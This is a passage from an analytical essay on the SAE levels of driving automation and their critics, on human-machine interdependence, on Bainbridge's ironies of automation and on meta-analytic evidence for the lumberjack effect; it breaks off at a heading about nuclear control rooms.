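The April 2021 edition of the SAE levels is still in force in late 2026. ISO and SAE International published a twin document, ISO/SAE PAS 22736, in August 2021, and it is still in its first edition. ISO had already marked it for revision by 30 October 2025, and in September 2026 the British Standards Institution's catalogue listed it as current but under review. The definitions are therefore the same as in 2021, although they may soon change.

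In the 2021 edition of J3016, SAE International clarified the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support. A remote driver operates the car from elsewhere, while a remote assistant helps a driverless car without driving it. The edition also allowed for a Level 3 vehicle with no one on board who could take over, as long as a remote person can. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer trend in which the standard began as a technical vocabulary, then covered more of the human roles, and later took in fleet operations and remote assistance centres. The standard still has six levels, but its text now covers work that the level numbers don't describe.

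### Twenty-four functional states behind six levels

Kaliardos (2022), who works on human factors for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), estimates in *Enough Fluff* how much the six levels compress. His main subject is aircraft, but he uses J3016 as a lesson from driving. He starts with three driving functions (controlling speed, controlling steering, and dealing with objects and events), then adds distinctions that apply to each.

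| Distinction | Functional states |
|---|---|
| Speed, steering, events | 3 |
| Each in normal running or in fallback | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Each with or without a judgement of whether the conditions suit the function | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| Each split into deciding and acting | 12 × 2 = 24 |

If a designer could assign each piece of work to either the person or the machine, 12 pieces would allow 4,096 divisions of work and 24 would allow about 16.8 million. Kaliardos doesn't calculate these totals, and he accepts that not every combination may matter. Most would be absurd, such as a car in which the machine decides when to brake in emergencies caused by fog and the person decides all other braking, including in emergencies caused by ice.

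Every classification groups unlike things together, so a large number of combinations doesn't show that six levels are too few. The lost differences must also matter for the purpose at hand, and some of them do. One example is the split between deciding and acting. One driverless taxi finds its own way round a blocked street, while another stops and waits for a remote assistant to choose a route, then steers itself. Both are at Level 4, but a company that runs a thousand taxis of the second kind needs many more staff, and its cars may all stop at once if the phone network fails.

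Kaliardos thinks the scheme may be adequate for the descriptive purpose SAE International claims for it. But he objects that the reasons for choosing these combinations are unclear, apart from "some progression of more automation," and that SAE International needs numerous notes and examples to explain them. The 2021 edition takes 41 pages to define six levels and the terms they rely on.

### The ladder of progress

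Critics also complain that the numbering makes the levels look like a progression toward Level 5. The Defense Science Board found that planners had read Sheridan's levels this way. SAE International rejects this reading of its own scale. It describes the levels as nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that the numbers are names, and denies that a higher level is better, more sophisticated or due to arrive later.

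A higher SAE level does not necessarily mean more advanced technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep everything else out of their way. A Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to engineer. The number of Level 4 vehicles in a country is therefore a poor measure of how advanced its car industry is.

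SAE International gave people reasons to see its driving levels as a ladder. It largely adopted an earlier German set of levels, added "full driving automation" at the top, and described the distinctions between levels as providing "a step-wise progression." The levels are also ordinal in one respect, the amount of driving the system does. The public is unlikely to treat the numbers as mere names when they follow that order and the last level is called "full."

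It is less certain how much harm this does. A town could make a shuttle safer by building a separate lane for it, and a carmaker could improve the way its car hands control back to the driver, but neither change would raise the vehicle's level. If investors reward higher levels, such improvements may get less funding. But companies had strong commercial reasons to want cars without paid drivers before anyone numbered the levels, so it would be difficult to show how much the numbering contributed.

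### The work left to the driver

Canellas and Haga make the most severe criticism of the levels, mainly of Level 2. They come from research on aviation and military systems. They open with the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in California in March 2018. Tesla responded that the crash could only have happened because Huang was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga count six fatal accidents involving automated vehicles up to the time of writing, five of them with Teslas at Level 2.

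At Level 2, SAE International makes the driver responsible for whatever the system doesn't do. The driver must supervise the feature, intervene when necessary, decide when to switch it on or off, and take over the whole driving task immediately when required. Canellas and Haga call this leftover allocation, in which engineers automate what the technology permits and assume that the person can do the rest. They argue that the leftover tasks don't make a sensible job. People are poor at watching for rare events over long periods, and a driver may suddenly have far too much to do after an hour of inactivity. Drivers who rarely practise also lose the skill they need in an emergency.

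In US law, a designer may be liable if scientists already knew of a systematic link between the kind of accident and a precaution the designer failed to take. Canellas and Haga believe that nearly 70 years of research on supervising machines establishes such a link, and that manufacturers therefore can't treat these crashes as unforeseeable driver errors.

J3016 lists the driver's duties openly, in half of a long table. But the roles in that table are what the manufacturer expects of people, and SAE International says plainly that they needn't match what people actually do. A feature can therefore be correctly classified as Level 2 even if hardly anyone can supervise it well. Canellas and Haga go too far when they describe the crashes as symptoms of the levels framework, because the driver would have the same tedious job if the car had no level assigned to it. Their case is stronger against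 regulators who treat a division of labour as workable because it is correct on paper.

At Level 3, the person may stop watching the road but must respond to a request to take over. According to SAE International, this person must also notice obvious failures that may not trigger a request, such as a broken suspension part. In a 2019 critique of the Level 3 definition, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Sheridan questioned its reliance on a driver who can take over properly when asked. Kaber thinks Level 3 should involve more human interaction than SAE's definition provides for, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. That would keep the driver better informed but take away the free time that makes a Level 3 feature attractive.

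People still have work to do at Level 4, though not necessarily in the car. SAE International's list of tasks for running a driverless fleet includes checking that vehicles are ready, dispatching them, dealing with emergencies and answering to the police. The level does not depend on how many cars each person looks after.

The level gives only a little information about who has authority over the vehicle. Up to Level 3, the system disengages immediately when the person asks. At Levels 4 and 5 it may delay, for example until the car has left a convoy too tightly spaced for a human to drive in safely. Some vehicles at these levels have no driver controls, and passengers may have only an emergency stop lever. SAE International strongly discourages the word "control" in this context because lawyers, engineers and the public use it in different senses. That caution is sensible, but it means that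 readers need more than the level number to learn who can overrule whom.

### Where the feature works

SAE International acknowledges in its standard that a system's role is independent of the conditions in which it performs that role, but merges the two into one set of levels "for simplicity." Level 4 therefore covers a car that parks itself in one garage, a shuttle on a university campus and a taxi that serves a whole city. A commuter who knows only that a car has a Level 4 feature can't tell whether it can take her to work.

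SAE International responds that an accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 must state both the level and the operational design domain. The complaint that the levels ignore place therefore applies more fairly to people who quote only the number than to the standard. But J3016 gives six numbered choices for the role and no comparable scheme for the conditions, which can involve road type, weather, light, speed and lane markings. Because the number is shorter, people naturally repeat it and omit the conditions.

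Whether a car's driving conditions count as unlimited, as Level 5 requires, depends partly on the reason for any limit. A car that could drive anywhere in the United States but could not legally enter Canada would still qualify for Level 5, because the limit would not come from its technology. A car whose software stopped it at the same border would not qualify, even though its passengers would have to get out at the same place.

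### What drivers understand

Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues at MIT's AgeLab used surveys to test whether consumers could interpret the six SAE levels (*Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, 2018). They compared the levels with an alternative they had written for consumers to clarify who is responsible for what, and found that its benefits were mixed. With both schemes, people were best at telling the extremes apart, so Seppelt and colleagues asked whether a simpler scheme would be better. The difficulty seems to lie partly in the middle categories themselves, where person and machine share the work, and new wording may not remove it.

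Most drivers see a system's brand name but never its level number. For *What's in a Name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that insurers fund, surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems. He told them the name of each system but not the make of the car. For the name "Autopilot," 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other four names. Since all five systems were at Level 2, the level can't explain the difference. The survey measured what the names suggest to the public, and owners who have used a system for months may understand it better.

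Owners can also be overconfident. Canellas and Haga cite a 2018 survey of 1,212 owners for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, in which some were willing to look away from the road or do other things while the technology was working. The survey concerned "advanced driver assistance systems," a label SAE International rejects as too broad because it covers warnings and emergency braking as well as cruise control. The survey is therefore better evidence of a general tendency to rely on technology than of confusion about any particular level.

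In *Beyond Levels of Automation*, Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues (2024) partly defend the levels. They find them very valuable to engineers, who need to know what a system can do, but not clear enough for users unless designers add other concepts. Users experience modes, the states a car can be in, and the transitions between them. Higher levels tend to bring more modes. A driver may believe the car is monitoring the road when it has just dropped back to a mode in which it isn't, an error aviation researchers call mode confusion. Flemisch and colleagues advise manufacturers not to offer every level that is technically possible, because drivers can tell only a limited number of modes apart.

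### Describing and prescribing

SAE International generally replies to its critics that J3016 describes features and imposes no requirements. A feature that fails the definition of Level 4 because it sometimes needs a remote person to take over is a Level 3 feature. This classification does not imply that the feature is unsafe or "non-compliant."

This answers the charge that SAE International tells companies what to build. It is less convincing as an account of how people use the levels, because SAE International also offers the standard as a framework for technical requirements and as a way to help define the scope of laws. The US Department of Transportation and the United Nations have both adopted the classification, according to *Levels of Automation*, a page from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the car industry's US trade association. Heavy Duty Trucking called it the de facto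 global standard, and FAME's *SAE taxonomy of driving automation* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated transport, lists it as the "current consensus."

Once a law refers to an SAE level, assigning that level to a feature has legal consequences. Canellas and Haga report that in 2020, Level 2 was the highest level that many US states allowed without formal regulation. Manufacturers assign the levels, and under SAE International's rules the person's role depends on both the system's design and the instructions to the user. A company could therefore keep a feature that does nearly all the driving at Level 2, and outside the stricter rules, by telling owners to supervise it at all times. A regulator can guard against this by testing whether people actually supervise the feature, but J3016 provides no such test.

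The same temptation exists in aviation. Kaliardos describes how an advisory committee on drones that fly beyond their pilots' sight recommended a few broad levels of automation to the FAA. The committee appeared to want these levels to determine the pilots' qualifications and the required equipment. He warns against this because the right qualifications depend on exactly what the pilot and the machine each do. When the FAA approves the design of a crewed aircraft, its specialists examine potentially hundreds of functions, individually and in combination, rather than using automation categories. This review is slow and expensive, which may be why legislators find the six SAE levels attractive.

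J3016 forbids qualified and fractional levels, but the industry widely uses "Level 2+" in marketing for features that do more than a basic Level 2 system. The plus sign draws attention to what the car can do, although the driver has the same duty to watch the road as at Level 2.

### Classifying by the person's role

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't use the SAE levels and starts instead from what the person must do and is answerable for. Its test is whether a car can drive itself safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in order to step in. Some features are authorised for use with a person at the controls, who becomes the "user-in-charge" when the feature is on. The user-in-charge is generally not liable for how the car drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A licensed operator oversees vehicles that need no such person.

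| Situation | SAE level | Person's role under the UK Act |
|---|---|---|
| A motorway feature steers and controls speed while the person watches the road | 2 | Driver |
| An authorised feature drives in traffic jams, and the person must take over on request | 3 | User-in-charge |
| A driverless taxi carries passengers | 4 | Passenger |
| A prototype of the same taxi runs with a safety driver who watches the road | 4 | Driver |

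The last two rows have the same level but different roles. The role is usually more useful to a court or an insurer because it determines who is responsible for a crash. It also prevents some marketing tactics, since the person is still the driver even if a feature is called "Level 2+". But a legal role gives no more information than a level about where a feature works, and an engineer would still need a way to describe the system.

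The scheme is largely untried. In June 2025 the UK government said it would allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, Britain has no users-in-charge as of late 2026, so there is no record of how well people perform the role. A user-in-charge works within the middle levels of automation, which consumers in the AgeLab surveys found hard to tell apart, and a clear legal status won't make people respond faster. The Act allows for this by requiring that the car can deal safely with a user who fails to take over, whereas a feature can qualify for Level 3 without that ability.

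## Why people and machines depend on each other at every level

A driver who has to take over on request depends on the car to issue the request early enough, and the car depends on the driver to be awake. Neither an SAE level nor a legal role describes how the two depend on each other while the car is moving. Critics see the same gap in every scale of automation. They argue that levels rank machines by how much they do alone, even though people and machines depend on each other at every level, including the highest. Testing that claim requires a definition of dependence.

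### Dependence and interdependence

Johnson and colleagues set out their definitions in a 2014 paper on coactive design, their method for designing joint work. They start with capacity, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that an activity requires. In their example, a robot fetching a can of soda has to plan a path to the refrigerator, avoid obstacles, open the door, recognise the right can and have enough battery for the trip. The robot is independent for that activity if it has everything required and dependent if it lacks anything. Context also matters, because a slow robot may be independent until somebody wants the soda within 30 seconds.

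Dependence in this sense is a fact about one party, whether or not anyone is there to help. Johnson and colleagues use "interdependence" for the complementary relationships through which two or more parties manage their dependencies in a joint activity, where what each does depends on what the other does over a sustained sequence of actions. In their train example, a cargo car can't move itself and an engine has nowhere to put cargo, so each supplies what the other lacks. If nobody wanted to move cargo, the engine could leave without the car. The definition therefore applies only to joint activities, so it supports only limited conclusions about machines that work alone.

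Interdependence is hard if the parties can't carry out the activity without it, and soft if the help is optional but makes the work faster, better or more reliable. For example, the roboticist Terry Fong built a robot that asked its operator questions such as "Are these rocks?" but made the decision itself if no answer came in time. Warnings and remarks such as "I'm running late" are also soft.

Johnson and colleagues say that good teams often differ from great ones in how well they manage soft interdependence, an observation they make without giving measurements. Soft interdependence matters for the argument about levels because a machine that can do a whole task alone may still do it better with help, so making it self-sufficient removes only hard interdependence.

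Help also creates new needs, as Johnson and colleagues show with a blind person and a guide dog. The dog makes up for the person's inability to see obstacles. But the person now has to direct the dog, which knows how to avoid a lamp post but not which shop its owner wants to visit. Dependencies can cascade in this way, with each remedy creating a need that calls for another remedy. A hospital robot that carries medicines saves a nurse the walk, but somebody must load it, tell it which ward to go to and notice when it gets stuck outside a lift.

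### Level 6 function by function

In their 2011 critique, Johnson and colleagues looked for such needs in Sheridan and Verplank's table, using their altered version of level 6, and added what each party might need from the other at every step:

| The human | Needs from the computer | The computer | Needs from the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests options | Whether it is working and available | Gets options | The request, the state of the surroundings, what the supervisor is doing |
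| Requests a selection | The options, their ranking, the factors that affect the choice | Selects an action | The request, the human's preferences |
| Approves the action | An action to approve, the reasoning behind it, how confident the computer is | Starts the action | The approval, any constraints on the activity |
| Requests a report | The state of the action and the surroundings, an estimate of progress | Tells the human | What to tell, to whom, when and how |

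The entries are possibilities for a hypothetical system. Suppose the operator of an undersea arm wants to lift a damaged cable. The computer finds three ways to grip it and selects the quickest. It can't select well without the information that she would rather lose an hour than break the cable, and she can't meaningfully approve the grip unless she can see why the computer chose it and its confidence in that choice. Her approval is a hard requirement because the arm won't move without it, while her request for a report afterwards is soft because the arm has already lifted the cable.

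The table also allows only the human to make requests and only the computer to provide information. If the operator notices on another screen that the current has picked up, she cannot use any of the eight functions to tell the computer. Johnson and colleagues infer that the levels rest on an unstated assumption that the human is a supervisor who starts the activity and has a duty to monitor it.

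In the description of level 6, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it," but the row contains no stop function. Johnson and colleagues suspect the oversight comes from the habit of treating joint work as a sequence. A person who might stop the computer has to watch it while it works, and a list of sequential steps doesn't show activities that happen at the same time.

The human can stop the computer by withholding approval, but only before the action starts. If the cable begins to slip a metre off the seabed, the operator needs a command that takes effect during the lift. SUPERMAN, the manipulator in Sheridan's own laboratory, had a stop button, so the engineers clearly understood the need. But someone who built a machine from the table alone would leave the button out. Adding it creates further needs, as the guide dog did. The operator must learn of the slip while she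 can still react, and the computer must be able to halt safely with a load suspended.

A designer can use the same table to predict what a higher level would change. Suppose the computer goes straight from getting options to selecting one, without a request. Johnson and colleagues identify two losses. The human no longer decides when the selection begins, and she no longer sees the options. If she knows that the quickest grip damaged a similar cable last week, she can't say so before the computer chooses. The time saved might be worth this loss, but the change in level number doesn't show it.

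### The substitution myth

A designer who only asks which tasks to automate may assume that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the work. Human factors researchers call this assumption the substitution myth and usually trace it to Fitts's 1951 list, later called MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at." *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts that Fitts's three main remedies for human weakness were training, design and automation.

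Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that no refinement of lists of who does what will help people and automation coordinate. The lists cover only how much each does, whereas automation changes the kind of work people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Dekker and Woods would ask instead, "How do we make them get along together?" The organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon had noticed a similar gap in accounts of how organisations divide work, which leave out problems of coordination if they treat managing as only assigning tasks.

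The remaining work changes, most simply because somebody has to check the machine. *Detecting Occurrences of the “Substitution Myth”* gives systems engineers a template in which any work that moves from a person to a machine brings supervision with it. Bradshaw and colleagues make the same point about a household robot, whose owner has to set its goals and watch its progress. They add that people rarely get to keep the time a machine saves. Under what Woods and his co-author Erik Hollnagel call the law of stretched systems, organisations use any improvement to demand more work at a faster pace.

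In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined the tasks left to operators in industrial plants where a computer controls the process and a person steps in when something goes wrong. She observed that the designer may see the operator as unreliable and want to eliminate the job, but still leaves the operator the tasks the designer doesn't know how to automate. Almost four decades later, Canellas and Haga made the same complaint about the tasks left to drivers at SAE Level 2.

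Taking over from automation is difficult because the skills for it fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to a sudden failure doesn't have that time. The process also behaves strangely during a failure, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite being out of practice. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them manually, experience their successors would never have.

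Watching the process is no easier, and Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." She cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can signal problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The automatic controls may also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no good basis for judging those decisions.

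Her remedies include regular practice at the controls or on a simulator. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work. A manager who had bought such a system to save on skilled labour would expect the opposite.

Bainbridge's paper synthesizes other people's studies and experience in plants, and she did not measure how much work automation saves or creates. Some of her evidence is mixed. In one study, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. In another, pilots controlled a single variable better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Automation can therefore save much labour and still change the work that remains. The substitution myth is wrong about how automation affects the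 remaining work, but refuting it doesn't show that a factory or an airline would do better with less automation.

Kaliardos applies the argument to errors. People in aviation often say that human error contributes to 80% of accidents and conclude that replacing people would prevent most accidents. He replies that errors shift when automation takes over a task, often to places where they matter more, and that accident statistics omit the accidents people prevented. Both points weaken that conclusion, but whether the total number of accidents would rise or fall depends on the system.

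### Full manual control and Level 10

The claim that people and machines depend on each other at every level can be read in two ways. The weak thesis is that someone always has to set a machine's goals, maintain it and deal with whatever it can't do. The strong thesis is that what people and machines need from each other while the machine is running always matters to its design. Coactive design relies on something close to the strong thesis, because it shapes the machine around those needs, but much of the evidence for interdependence supports only the weak one.

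The claim that people and machines depend on each other is easy to defend even at the bottom of the scale, as long as a machine is involved. Level 1 of Sheridan and Verplank's table shows no exchange between the human and the computer. But they drew up the table for undersea work, where the operator still depended on the vehicle's cameras to see and on its arm to reach the seabed. If the picture lags by two seconds, a designer has to allow for that even though the computer decides nothing. Digging a hole with a spade is also manual work, but calling that interdependence would be a stretch.

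Interdependence is harder to show at level 10, where the computer decides everything and ignores the human. But Bradshaw and colleagues deny that any system is autonomous without qualification. They argue that autonomy describes how well a machine, its work and its situation fit together, so engineers can't install it as a component, and it can vanish when the situation changes. They give the example of a Navy SEAL, who seems highly autonomous but depends on his team, which in turn depends on the wider mission. Even a thermostat works alone only until it drifts out of calibration.

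These examples establish the weak thesis. Bainbridge had supported it by quoting a 1975 observation that even highly automated electric power networks need people for supervision, maintenance and improvement. But a defender of levels can accept all of this, because Sheridan and Verplank's level 10 concerned one decision, and assigning that level to a decision doesn't imply that the computer never needs repairs. The weak thesis also applies to devices as simple as a kettle, so it gives a designer little guidance about what to build.

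NASA's Remote Agent is a hard case for the strong claim that people and machines depend on each other at every level. The software was made to direct uncrewed spacecraft on distant planetary missions, and according to Bradshaw and colleagues, NASA designed it expressly to work without humans in the loop. Signals from Earth would have arrived too late for a spacecraft to deal with an urgent problem or take advantage of an unexpected chance to do science. If a signal takes 20 minutes each way, the spacecraft must wait at least 40 minutes for an answer to a question, so people on Earth can't help with any decision that must be made sooner.

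The delay doesn't rule out slower forms of help. A spacecraft that abandons its plan to photograph an unexpected plume would still have to report what it did, so that the scientists could revise the next day's plan. Designers therefore have to support interdependence over hours and days, but not within the urgent decision. Bainbridge describes a similar limit on Earth. She says that a process that can fail within seconds, such as a pressurized-water nuclear reactor, needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says, nobody should build the plant.

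Factories raise a different difficulty, because people are close enough to help but may have nothing useful to add. Bradshaw and colleagues concede that there is a good case for minimising human involvement in some manufacturing jobs. A welding robot in a locked cage, making the same joint on identical parts all day, doesn't need to explain its reasoning or ask for preferences. Robotics Through Science Fiction's *substitution myth*, a short explainer, warns that manufacturers often budget for a robot's price but overlook hidden costs such as extra maintenance and changes to the flow of work. Maintenance falls under the weak thesis. Changes to the flow of work may matter while the robot is running, for instance if the worker at the next station now has to place each part within a millimetre of the right spot. But that is a need to settle when laying out the production line, and a fixture and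 a fault light may be enough to meet it.

One could save the strong thesis by drawing the boundary of the activity more widely. The spacecraft belongs to a mission and the robot to a factory, and both the mission and the factory involve people throughout. But a wide enough boundary makes the thesis true of everything, which reduces it to the weak thesis. The definition of interdependence presupposes a joint activity but gives no criterion for where one ends, so it doesn't settle how wide the boundary should be.

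Bradshaw and colleagues have better evidence for a narrower claim. They write that people with expertise played crucial roles in virtually all of the most challenging deployments of their time, including military drones, NASA rovers, underwater vehicles and robots that inspect disaster sites. They insist that people weren't there only to make up for the machines' limitations, because joint activities "were—or should have been—intrinsically part" of these missions. That phrase mixes a description with a recommendation. The examples are also all tasks that no machine of 2013 could do alone, so they can't show whether people would still be needed if the machines improved.

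They make a stronger argument about the US Navy, which hoped that more capable machines would let it run large ships with smaller crews. A machine that performs every task perfectly but can't coordinate with anyone is a nuisance in a group whose goals keep shifting, and the better it works alone, the less anyone may notice the problem beforehand. This argument applies even if the machine's skills have no weakness, but only where people work nearby towards goals that change, which was not true of the welding robot.

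The strong thesis therefore holds only under certain conditions. What people and machines need from each other during operation matters when a person can learn something in time to act on it, and either has something to contribute or must fit their own work around the machine's. One cannot tell from a level number whether these conditions hold. The caged robot and a driverless taxi might both make a given decision at level 10, but only the taxi has passengers, pedestrians and remote assistants who must anticipate what it will do next.

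### Whether interdependence makes a machine a teammate

Writers on interdependence often describe the machine as a member of a team. Johnson and colleagues want robots to behave less like remotely operated tools or solitary automatons and more like "interdependent teammates." Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue in *How to make automated systems team players* that, from the start, users must be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily when they see a need.

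Kaliardos objects to the vocabulary of human-automation teaming. He sees automation as a tool for reaching people's goals, and he finds that descriptions of teaming borrow the traits of good human teams, such as mutual trust and shared understanding, without specifying what a machine must do to have them. Shneiderman would also rather have designers build powerful tools that people control than artificial teammates.

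The objection matters in practice when a regulator has to approve a design. US rules require cockpit controls to be convenient and to prevent confusion. Both requirements describe effects on pilots, which test pilots can judge. The Federal Aviation Administration doesn't accept "situation awareness" alone as the intended function of a display. The manufacturer of a collision-avoidance system's traffic display has to say what pilots will use it for, such as finding the other aircraft through the window or preparing for a manoeuvre. Kaliardos doubts that an inspector could test a machine for "mutual trust" in the same way.

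Other specialists defend the language of teams. Rieth (2023), in *Automation Myth #4*, a paper for the European Union's rail agency, rejects the belief that automation makes teaming impossible and describes a shift from automation as a tool to automation as a team member. According to Drogoul and Palanque (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency also uses the term and distinguishes two kinds of human-AI teaming. In cooperation, the person and the system work together with distinct goals, and in collaboration they work towards the same one. These definitions are more precise than "mutual trust," but an inspector would still need to know what it means for a particular system to have a goal.

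The claim about interdependence does not depend on the metaphor. Johnson and colleagues themselves illustrate interdependence with an engine and a cargo car, neither of which is capable of trust or understanding. Every entry in the level 6 table could also be written as an ordinary engineering requirement. For example, "The human needs the reasoning behind the decision" might become a rule that the display must show the three factors that most influenced the choice before the approval button works. Kaliardos could accept such a rule, and he already accepts the central point of the substitution myth.

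The metaphor of the machine as a colleague is still useful for finding requirements. Good colleagues mention when they are running late, so a designer who has one in mind may add a progress estimate that a list of tasks would never have suggested. Shneiderman's tools could also show progress estimates, but a designer who is thinking of a tool is less likely to add one.

The comparison with human teams misleads most about responsibility. Members of a human team have obligations to each other and share the blame when they fail. Johnson and colleagues describe participants as sharing an obligation to coordinate, but Bradshaw and colleagues, a group that includes three of the same researchers, hold that only people can be responsible for outcomes and only people decide how to delegate authority. If a hospital robot takes the wrong medicine to a ward, investigators have to ask who loaded it, who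 programmed it and who decided to let it travel unsupervised.

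## Whether levels of automation predict human performance

Defenders of levels can accept that people and machines depend on each other and still have a strong reply, which is that levels predict how well people will perform. Even a crude ranking can do this. School grades combine unlike abilities in one number, but universities use them because they help predict how a student will do. Similarly, if crews with more automation reliably recovered worse from a breakdown, a designer would want to know how automated a system was, even if the scale was crude.

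### The lumberjack effect

The best-known prediction, called the lumberjack effect, is that more automation improves performance while the automation works but makes performance worse when it fails. The name refers to trees, which fall farther the taller they are. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of a system that helps surgeons keep their bearings during an operation. With a more automated version, surgeons should work faster and more accurately, with less effort. But if the system makes a mistake, they should do worse than they would with a less automated one.

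The proposed explanation is that people with less to do can turn their attention to other work and gradually lose situation awareness, which slows their recovery when the automation stops. A presentation on NASA's online academy adds that designers can reduce this harm by making the automation more transparent, which helps people stay aware.

Bainbridge had already described how operators lose track of what an automated plant is doing. The lumberjack effect adds that the harm from failures grows with the degree of automation, which a designer could use to decide how much to automate. If the harm stays small up to a certain degree and then rises steeply, the designer should stop at that degree. If it rises with every increase in automation, the designer has to weigh it against each gain in routine performance.

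### Eighteen experiments

In 2014, the psychologist Linda Onnasch and colleagues, including Wickens, tested the lumberjack effect with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

Onnasch and colleagues ranked conditions only within each experiment, using degree of automation, which rises with a higher level or a later stage. They declined to rank a high level at an early stage against a low level at a later one because they had no confidence that anyone could measure stages and levels in common units. None of the 18 experiments included such a pair. The meta-analysis therefore avoids the problem of the scan reader and the drug pump, but it gives no basis for predicting which device would leave hospital staff worse prepared for a failure.

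Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the results as well. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation. If performance improves significantly at each step, the conditions get ranks 1, 2 and 3. If only the most automated condition differs from the others, it gets 3 and the other two each get 1.5. Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings, measures how closely the order of performance matches the order of automation. It runs from −1 to 1. In the first case it is 1, and in the second it is 0.82. An experiment with no significant differences scores 0. Onnasch and colleagues averaged these values, weighting every experiment equally, and tested whether the average differed from zero in the direction they had predicted.

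| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with automation | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Main task, after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Second task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The evidence is strong that more automation improves routine performance, which rose in 12 of the 16 experiments and fell in only one. The evidence for drawbacks is weaker. Performance after a failure fell in five of nine experiments, while situation awareness fell in five of eleven, rose in two and did not change in four. The p-values are also one-tailed, meaning they count only chance results in the predicted direction. That is legitimate for a prediction made in advance, but a two-tailed test would double them, to about 0.06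 for performance after a failure and 0.10 for situation awareness.

Ranking the results also discards their size. In an experiment with only two conditions, any significant difference, however small, gives a correlation of 1 or −1, while a large difference that just misses significance counts as 0. Onnasch and colleagues acknowledged that this coarse coding might have led them to underestimate the trends.

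Their most useful finding for designers was that automation correlated more strongly with performance when it went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of this boundary, the correlation rose to 0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation, so they are readier to take over. They recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from a failure matters. They rejected the simple rule that medium levels are best, because every increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

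This advice is plausible, but the figure of −0.90 is based on very little data. The table of results gives a value for the main task after a failure for only two of the six experiments, −0.82 and −1. Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both. Two results from one research group can suggest a boundary, but other groups would have to find it too before a designer could rely on it.

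### Students and professionals

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at the other four and found almost no pattern. Military personnel who were new to routing drones did worse with more automation (a correlation of −0.82). Active-duty personnel who scheduled several drones at once showed no effect, and neither did air traffic controllers. Airline pilots in a full simulator did better with more automation (a correlation of 1).

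For routine performance, the published values average 0.05 in these four experiments with professionals and 0.66 in the twelve with students. But four results that range from −0.82 to 1 can't establish how professionals generally perform. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance on the main task after a failure, which is the half of the lumberjack effect that matters most for safety. The four experiments therefore don't refute the effect among professionals, because they leave that half almost untested.

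Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels may give valid predictions for simple work. They suggest that dropping the four experiments would improve the predictions for laboratory tasks that students can learn in a few hours. They object that Onnasch and colleagues published no warning against applying the results to complex workplaces.

Mica Endsley, who developed a leading method for measuring situation awareness, interprets the same experiments differently. She points out that the drone-routing experiment had only six participants and the scheduling experiment only three at each level, so neither was likely to detect an effect. In the scheduling experiment, high automation still tended to make performance worse (p = 0.07). The controllers did better with their aid in normal traffic, but when the aid was unreliable they tended to do worse than without it (p = 0.14). Endsley counts this result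 as support for the lumberjack effect, although the meta-analysis scored the experiment as 0 on every measure. Coders can disagree about whether an experiment shows the effect, which is a reason to distrust firm conclusions from so few experiments.

Research on drivers suggests that the effect of automation depends on how people use their spare attention. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier experiments, found that drivers who did other things had worse situation awareness than in manual driving, both with adaptive cruise control and with high automation. Only high automation let them do other things, however, since adaptive cruise control still required them to watch the road. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on partial automation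 as mixed, with some studies finding that it led to a poor level of workload and others that workload was about the same as in manual driving. Predicting how well a driver will take over would require knowing whether the driver has been doing something else, such as reading messages, as well as what the car can do.

### The nuclear control room

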